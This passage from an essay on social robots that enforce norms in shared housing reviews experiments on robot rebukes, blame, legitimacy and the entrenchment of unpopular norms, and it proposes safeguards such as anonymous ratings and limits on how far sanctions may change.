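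People sometimes obey a robot that tells them off. Jois and Wagner describe a study by Mizumaru and colleagues, who observed how human security guards approach people to admonish or help them. The researchers then programmed a humanoid robot to use both approaches on pedestrians who were looking at their phones. More pedestrians complied when the robot used the admonishing approach. Moving like a guard may have given the robot some of a guard's authority, but compliance alone can't show that people thought it had any.

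### Evidence from three countries

All of these studies leave open whether a robot gains acceptance by following the norms of the community it is in. The best-known evidence that it does not comes from *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022). Winkle, Jackson and colleagues showed videos to 66 people in the United States, 82 in Sweden and 77 in Japan, all from universities. In the videos, a female-looking robot tells two young people that it would like to work with more girls. One of them, a boy, swears at it and says that girls belong in the kitchen. Depending on the version, the robot declines to respond, answers that gender-balanced teams make better robots, or calls him an idiot. Winkle and colleagues describe the last two replies as breaking gender norms, because they challenge the expectation that women will tolerate abuse.

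The robot was more credible when it gave the reasoned answer than when it declined to respond. This seems to have held in all three countries, since the effect of the reply did not appear to depend on the country. The evidence on the counterattack was inconclusive. Credibility here combined qualities such as expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, and did not include a right to rebuke anyone.

Winkle and colleagues also asked how the robot should have responded, offering four options. The robot could express understanding of the boy's frustration and apologize, express understanding without apologizing, avoid the subject, or counterattack.

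| Preferred response | United States (men / women) | Sweden (men / women) | Japan (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, without an apology | 63% / 82% | 55% / 70% | 43% / 57% |
| Understanding, with an apology | 8% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 29% / 24% |

The most popular response was the same in all three countries, but people in Japan were far more willing to have the robot apologise. Counterattacking came second in the United States and Sweden and last in Japan. So the same reasoned answer could make the robot more credible in all three countries, even though people disagreed about what form the ideal response should take. Participants' academic backgrounds differed by country, and the Japanese group watched Western actors with subtitles, so culture may not explain all of the difference.

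These results are evidence against local fit only if the participants expected women, or robots that look like women, to put up with abuse, since that is the norm the robot broke. Winkle and colleagues didn't ask about this. They did measure some related attitudes. Participants in Japan, for instance, agreed more than the other participants that girls find computer science harder than boys do, but someone can believe that and still think a girl should answer back when a boy abuses her. If few participants expected women or such robots to put up with abuse, the robot that answered back was following their norms, and the result is what a supporter of local fit would predict.

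Pluralistic ignorance could produce the same result. Students might privately reject the idea that women should stay silent but believe that most other students support it. A designer who asked them what people expect would program a silent robot, and the students would find it less credible than one that spoke up. To detect this, researchers could ask participants, before showing them the video, what they think the robot should do and what they think others would say. Until then, the study is better evidence against guessing a community's norms from its reputation than against following norms that its members hold.

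The boy in the video had broken a norm against abuse that participants in all three countries probably shared. By answering him, the robot upheld that norm but broke a metanorm about how a female target should respond. People may care more about whether a regulator follows their norms about what is wrong than whether it follows their customs about who has to keep quiet.

Research on human punishers gives some support for local fit. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments and concludes that when people morally agree with a punished act, they see the punisher as less legitimate and are less willing to obey the law. If people respond to robots in the same way, a robot that punishes teasing will lose legitimacy among residents who see nothing wrong with it. Reducing the sanction to a private word wouldn't solve this, because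 these residents object to any punishment. The same would apply to dissenters in a house where the majority supports the rule.

### Blame for a robot that does nothing

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, studied how people blame robots, not how robots should blame people. In the second of two experiments, they analysed answers from 712 students in Japan and 422 online participants in the United States. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, opened a chute and caused the death of one other miner. They said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had done, and used a slider to rate how much blame he or it deserved.

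When the human or robot opened the chute, people blamed the two about equally (41.2 for the human and 42.4 for the robot). When the chute stayed shut, they blamed the robot more (23.7 compared with 14.3 for the human). This pattern did not differ detectably between the countries, but Americans assigned more blame overall, averaging 36.5 compared with 26.6 in Japan. As with Houses A and B, two groups can have the same pattern of judgments but use different scales.

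Their norms for robots differed too. In Japan, 50.6% thought it was permissible for the robot to open the chute, but only 39.7% thought it was for the human. Among Americans, the figures were nearly equal, at 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. So a designer in Japan couldn't safely assume that people will allow a robot to do what they allow each other to do, or forbid it what they forbid each other. The surveys discussed earlier have the same limitation, since they covered sanctions between people.

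The experiment concerned choices between lives, so it is weak evidence that residents would blame a robot for ignoring an insult. The difference in blame for inaction was also not statistically significant in the American sample alone. Still, a designer who keeps a robot silent to avoid controversy shouldn't assume that people will judge its silence as leniently as a human bystander's.

### Judges, hearings and reasons

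People also judge a decision by the process behind it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an algorithm less fair than those before a human judge. According to Kim and Phillips, the cases included consumer refunds, bail and imprisonment. Giving people a hearing and making the machine's decisions easier to understand reduced the gap. Chen and colleagues think such measures could perhaps even eliminate it, while Kim and Phillips report that the measures did not close it completely.

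Kim and Phillips cite a 2020 study by Araujo and colleagues in which people thought AI decisions about whether to start a criminal case were fairer than human ones, though this did not hold for parking tickets. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested three kinds of public decision with 4,250 participants. Giving reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer, and reasons specific to the individual case largely removed the machine's disadvantage.

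A robot in the common room might therefore gain more acceptance by explaining its rebuke and listening to the reply than by estimating severity more precisely. This would also fit Duff's view that anyone who calls a person to account must hear the answer. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches. A robot that used an unfamiliar standard but gave people a proper hearing might even gain more acceptance than one that matched local norms perfectly but refused to discuss its decision.

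Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, studied people who faced a real loss of money. In each round of their game, four players received 200 points each and chose how much to contribute to a shared project. Anyone who contributed less than the full amount was penalized, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player set the penalty. In one version, each shortfall had two possible penalties. For example, a player who contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human could decide which to impose.

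Players considered the milder penalty fairer when a human chose it than when the computer did. The penalty was equally severe in both cases, so proportionality can't explain the difference. A human who took 95 points when they could have taken 150 was showing mercy, whereas the computer picked 95 at random. Otherwise, players rated human and computer penalties as about equally fair. Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a human to be angry with them, so their preference doesn't necessarily mean they thought the computer had a right to punish them.

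### Being accepted and being entitled

Every experiment in this section measures what people think or do, so none can establish whether a robot, or whoever installs it, is entitled to punish. If a landlord puts a robot in the common room without asking anyone, the tenants may come to like and accept it because its rebukes are apt, but the landlord may still have had no right to subject them to it. If the residents instead vote to install one, with a right of appeal to the warden, a man it rebukes for using a slur may say that no machine can tell him what to do, but his refusal doesn't cancel the authority the vote gave the robot.

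*Castigation by Robot* argues that authority often requires the ability to punish. But being able to punish people, for example by locking a door, doesn't give a robot the right to enforce norms, and neither does being effective at getting everybody to obey.

Acceptance could still help give a robot the right to sanction people if it amounts to consent. When residents know what the robot records, agree to let it sanction them and can withdraw their agreement, they have given it some authority over themselves. A favourable rating gives it much less authority. A third-party rater who calls a rebuke "just right" is judging what happened to someone else, and may never have agreed to let the robot rebuke her. A robot that adjusts its sanctions until the ratings improve will also tend to get good ratings whether or not it has any right to impose them.

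A likeable robot may make it harder to notice that something is wrong. Mott and colleagues warn that people can use a socially skilled and agreeable robot to deceive others or watch them for unjust ends. Kim and Korman add that a robot's feedback should not replace moral feedback from other people or accountability to them. If the residents grow so comfortable with the robot that they stop speaking up when someone insults a neighbour, the victim loses their support, which the robot's rebukes can't replace.

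Acceptance still matters, because a regulator that everybody ignores can't protect anyone. If most residents understand how the robot works and still don't want it to judge them, that is a good reason to switch it off, even if outsiders think its sanctions are fair. The house should then give anyone who relied on the robot another way to get help.

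## Whether adapting to local norms entrenches bad ones

Residents may accept a robot because it follows their norms, even when some of those norms are bad. By enforcing the bad ones, the robot could make them harder to change.

Suppose a house has 100 residents, and custom forbids younger people to contradict older ones at dinner. Twenty residents believe in the custom. The other 80 privately think it is silly, but each assumes most of the house supports it. A new robot learns the house's standard from what people say in front of each other and counts everyone who doesn't object as a supporter. It then rebukes younger residents who contradict their elders. Anyone who criticises the custom at dinner now risks a rebuke as well as disapproving looks, so some critics go quiet. At its next update, the robot finds fewer objections, raises its estimate of the custom's popularity, and enforces the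 custom more firmly.

Some invented numbers show how far this could go. The 80 opponents differ in how much unpleasantness they will put up with in order to object, spread evenly from 0 to 10. Disapproving looks cost 5, so 40 people object openly before the robot arrives. The robot's sanction adds k × a to that cost, where a is the share of residents who seemed to support the custom at the last update and k is how much the sanction hurts at full strength. The number who still object is

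D = 8 × (5 − k × a)

or zero if the result is negative.

| | Mild sanction (k = 1) | Moderate sanction (k = 3) | Harsh sanction (k = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open critics before the robot | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After one update | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| After two updates | 35 | 22 | 0 |
| After many updates | 35 | 21 | 0 |
| Apparent supporters in the end | 65 | 79 | 100 |

No one's opinion changes between columns, but under the harsh sanction the robot records unanimous support for a custom that 80% of the house rejects. Keeping sanctions mild would therefore protect critics as well as offenders.

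The example depends on pluralistic ignorance. Residents can't see each other's private opinions, so they infer them from what people do in public. A robot that claims to apply the house's own standard gives residents, especially new ones, another reason to misjudge what the others think.

### Punishment that sustains a harmful norm

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people will punish each other in support of behaviour that harms their own group. In Melbourne, 232 students in 58 groups of four played 20 rounds of an investment game. Each round, every player received 30 tokens and could contribute up to 20 to the group. In the harmful version, each contributed token paid 0.2 tokens to each of the four players, so the group lost a fifth of what its members put in. If everyone contributed 20, each ended the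 round with 30 − 20 + (0.2 × 80) = 26 tokens instead of 30. In a neutral version, each player received 0.25 tokens per contributed token, so the group broke even. In half the groups, players could also punish each other, giving up one token for every three they took from someone else.

When players could punish each other, the average contribution rose from 0.7 tokens to 3.4 in the harmful version and from 1.6 to 5.6 in the neutral one. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it. In the harmful version, players who could punish earned 10.8 tokens less over the game. The extra contributions alone would account for exactly that loss (2.7 × 0.2 × 20), so the figure seems to leave out what the punishment cost them.

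Revenge can explain some punishment of cooperative players in other experiments, but it probably doesn't here, because players couldn't tell who had punished them. They mostly said they punished for fairness or to increase contributions. In a second experiment, 115 people read the rules of the harmful game and earned money for guessing how most others would judge each possible contribution. More than half guessed "very inappropriate" for contributing nothing, although doing so was best for the group.

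Thirty of these people also saw the record of an earlier game with punishment. Those who saw more punishment condemned contributing nothing more strongly (the rank correlation between punishment and approval of contributing nothing was −0.67). They may have taken the punishment as evidence of what people in the game considered wrong, as a newcomer to the house might take the robot's rebukes. But the games with more punishment probably differed in other ways too, so the punishment may not have caused the harsher judgments.

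Abbink and colleagues can't tell whether their players were following a social norm or were personally committed to generosity. Either way, many players may have sincerely believed that people ought to contribute, so the experiment is evidence about harmful norms rather than unpopular ones. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* argues that people punish selfish acts rather than unusual ones. If so, people may sustain a harmful norm mainly when it looks like fairness or generosity, whereas a robot that learns norms from behaviour could sustain other harmful norms too.

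A robot that only praised people could also entrench bad norms. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that socially inefficient contributions increased when players could reward one another.

### People who enforce norms they reject

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) studied why people punish others for breaking a norm they don't believe in themselves. They argue that people who have conformed under pressure worry about looking insincere, and criticise dissenters to prove that they mean it.

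In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third also contained vinegar. Before giving a rating, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, whom the computer had simulated. All four rated one of the identical wines far below the other, and just over half the students did the same. A sixth taster, also simulated, then correctly rated the two wines the same. The students then graded one another's ability as tasters, either anonymously or in front of the group. Those who had conformed graded the lone dissenter below the other tasters in public, but above them in private.

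The second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic essay, which 76 students believed was by a Harvard philosopher. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing others praise it. Again, those who had praised the essay marked down a dissenter when their grades were public, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as everyone else.

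This punishment also misleads the people who see it. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed the private opinion of someone who had publicly praised the essay. Their average guess was 7.7 out of 10 if he had also given a critic of the essay a low grade, and 6.3 if he hadn't. In the residence, an older student who privately dislikes the dinner custom might call a rebuke "just right" to avoid suspicion, and both his neighbours and the robot would then count him as a supporter of the custom.

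Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to cases in which audiences readily suspect that an enforcer is hiding something. The pressure to conform also has limits. When Willer and colleagues ran a pilot in which the simulated tasters preferred the wine with vinegar, the students rejected the consensus. Participants in these experiments risked nothing by criticising the dissenter, and rating wine is very different from following a moral norm. But the students were strangers, and people who have to live together may feel more pressure to conform.

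Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated how such a norm could spread when a few fanatics support it and the vast majority oppose it. Fanatics could start a cascade of false support in some populations, but not in one where everyone was connected to everyone else. A house where all 100 residents eat together may therefore be safer than one that divides into corridors and cliques. A robot could weaken this protection if it learned the custom in the corridor where most of the 20 believers live and then enforced it throughout the building.

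### Robots that weaken norms by asking questions

A robot can also change people's norms without punishing anyone. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 online participants videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one version, a man told the robot to knock over "the computer" when there were two, and it asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. In the other, he asked it to inspect the computer, and it asked the same question. Before and after the video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 to 7.

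Ratings rose about one standard deviation more among people who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over (95% credible interval 0.5 to 1.6). These participants also became more likely to think that the robot considered the act permissible. The question makes the robot sound willing to obey, but it may ask only because its software resolves ambiguous words before checking whether a command is wrong, and it might still refuse the command.

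Jackson and Williams admit that the man's command alone could have caused the change, since no group heard the command without the robot's question. *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018), an earlier study from the same laboratory, used a written description instead of a video. The average permissibility rating among its 47 participants rose from 2.4 to 3.8, but the study had no control group. The video experiment repeated the finding with a better design, but not with an independent team.

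The laboratory later tested a remedy. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) had the robot check whether every possible meaning of a command was morally acceptable before responding, and they report that this reduced both problems. In the residence, if someone told the robot to lock "the new girl" out for answering back, it should refuse before asking which girl they meant.

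These experiments measured opinions shortly after a brief exchange, so they can't show whether the change lasts or affects what people do. There appears to be no long-term field study of a norm-enforcing robot, so it is unknown whether a real house would drift over a year as the imaginary one did.

### Robots that refuse local norms

A designer could respond by having the robot ignore local norms, but the robot might then impose an outsider's values on people who had settled the matter for themselves. Suppose the residents have freely agreed not to eat in the common room before sunset while some of them are fasting. A designer abroad might mistake this courtesy for religious coercion and program the robot to rebuke anyone who reminds others of it. *Voice in the Machine* (2023) warns that robots that use language may encode and perpetuate the norms of dominant groups. The staff at a company's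 headquarters can be such a group, just as the older men in a house can.

The residents might also defend the custom more fiercely because a machine had attacked it. *Deviant or Wrong?* (2017) points out that in experiments where punishment backfires, a single party often sets the rule. People may then doubt that the rule is legitimate, which makes it easier to accept the penalty and excuse their own selfishness. A university that programs the robot without asking residents is also a single party setting the rule, so it has good reason to consult them. But the threat of a backlash doesn't prove that the local norm is right, since men who enjoy being deferred to will resent almost any reform.

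Designers could also have a robot refuse to enforce a norm without punishing the people who hold it. The robot could stay out of both the dinner custom and the fasting agreement, and leave residents to uphold or criticise them. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* gives a further reason for restraint. In its model, people with different preferences can often live side by side, each doing as they like, but they may no longer be able to once they start punishing one another. Staying out is harder to defend when a norm itself injures someone, as when the house expects a young woman to put up with abuse.

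### The Confucian case for rebukes

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue more hopefully, in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, that if robots can weaken norms by accident, they could also strengthen them on purpose. They cite an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz in which a robot's refusals and displays of distress persuaded people to abandon possibly unethical actions.

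The argument draws on early Confucian ethics, which derives a person's duties from roles such as parent, minister or friend. A good friend tells you when you are going wrong, because she cares what kind of person you are becoming. Zhu and colleagues think that a robot teammate or companion should have a similar role, and should rebuke people who make unethical requests even if that is impolite. Such rebukes might help people develop reciprocity (*shu*), not treating others in ways you wouldn't want to be treated, and the "heart of shame," an innate tendency that the philosopher Mencius thought could grow into righteousness. The eventual aim is for people to examine their own conduct without needing the robot's blame.

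The argument comes with conditions. The robot should speak in time, preferably when it recognises a bad intention and before anyone acts on it. It should blame someone only if doing so is likely to make them reflect. People must see the robot as an agent, and it must understand its relationship to them, since a rebuke that suits a friend may not suit a stranger or a parent. Zhu and colleagues leave future experiments to test whether a robot's rebukes encourage reflection, reciprocity or shame.

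The argument assumes that the robot defends norms people share, so the robot cultivates the morals it has learned. In the house with the dinner custom, a young woman whom it rebukes for contradicting an older man might come to feel ashamed of speaking up. If she then learned to blame herself, as the robot is meant to teach people to do, the custom would no longer need a robot to enforce it, and the records would show neither a violation nor an objection.

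Reciprocity offers a way to avoid entrenching bad norms, because residents can use it to judge the custom as well as the woman. If the older man would not accept being silenced at dinner because of his age, he is the one who should reconsider. But a robot that raised this with him would be questioning a local norm instead of enforcing it, and its designers would have to decide in advance that reciprocity outranks custom. The robot should also let the young woman respond, as Duff requires of anyone who calls another person to account.

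### Safeguards against drift

Anonymous rating has the best evidence behind it, though Willer and colleagues tested it with wine and essays, not with a robot. In the house with the dinner custom, all 80 opponents could object without consequences, and the robot would find only 20 supporters. It could then publish the totals to show the 80 how many others agree with them. However, anonymity does little when people sincerely hold a harmful norm. The players in Abbink's experiment were anonymous to each other and punished anyway. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in a small house, where everyone may guess who the two objectors in a corridor are.

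Penalties that expire would stop one offence from silencing someone for good. A resident who has lost access to the common room may miss the meetings where people discuss the rules, so any suspension should end quickly and the robot should then delete it from her record. But deleting old ratings on the same schedule would be a mistake. The robot's first survey recorded 40 objections, before its rebukes had discouraged anyone from objecting, and those rebukes made the later surveys less reliable. A designer who gives recent ratings more weight to keep up with changing norms will favour the ratings that the robot has distorted most.

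To protect dissent, the house could forbid the robot to sanction anyone for criticising a norm, even if the criticism breaks that norm. In the numerical example, this would bring the number of open critics back to 40, but no higher, because the robot can't stop the disapproving looks. The dissenter in Willer and colleagues' study got bad grades from other people, with no robot involved. So critics may also need someone outside the house they can talk to in confidence.

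Scheduled review would help with norms that have already lost their support. In *Living a Lie*, an experiment on hiding one's opinions, Duffy and Lafky (2018) found that people's lack of awareness of each other's views still matters after a once unpopular view has become the majority's. A review by show of hands could easily miss such a change. Suspending enforcement of a norm for a month and then holding a secret ballot would be more informative. Abbink's results give some indirect support for the suspension, because contributions fell over time in groups that couldn't punish. But those groups had never been able to punish, so the results can't show what happens when enforcement stops.

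The remaining safeguard limits how far the standard may move. On a scale from 0 (no response) to 4 (suspension), the house could require that

|p_new − p_old| ≤ 1

between one review and the next, where p is the sanction for a given violation. This would prevent sudden jumps, but the robot could still go from saying nothing to suspending people in four reviews. Measuring the change from the original standard instead would stop that, but if the original standard was bad, the same limit would block reform. The house could let the robot soften sanctions for breaking customs like the one at dinner on its own, and require a secret ballot before it makes them harsher. For slurs and threats, softening can be the dangerous direction, so the ballot should cover changes either way.

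Of these safeguards, only anonymous rating seems to have been tested directly, and only in single sessions. A residence could start by giving two similar houses identical robots, with secret ballots in one and open ratings in the other. After a year, researchers could compare each robot's standard with what residents say in confidence.
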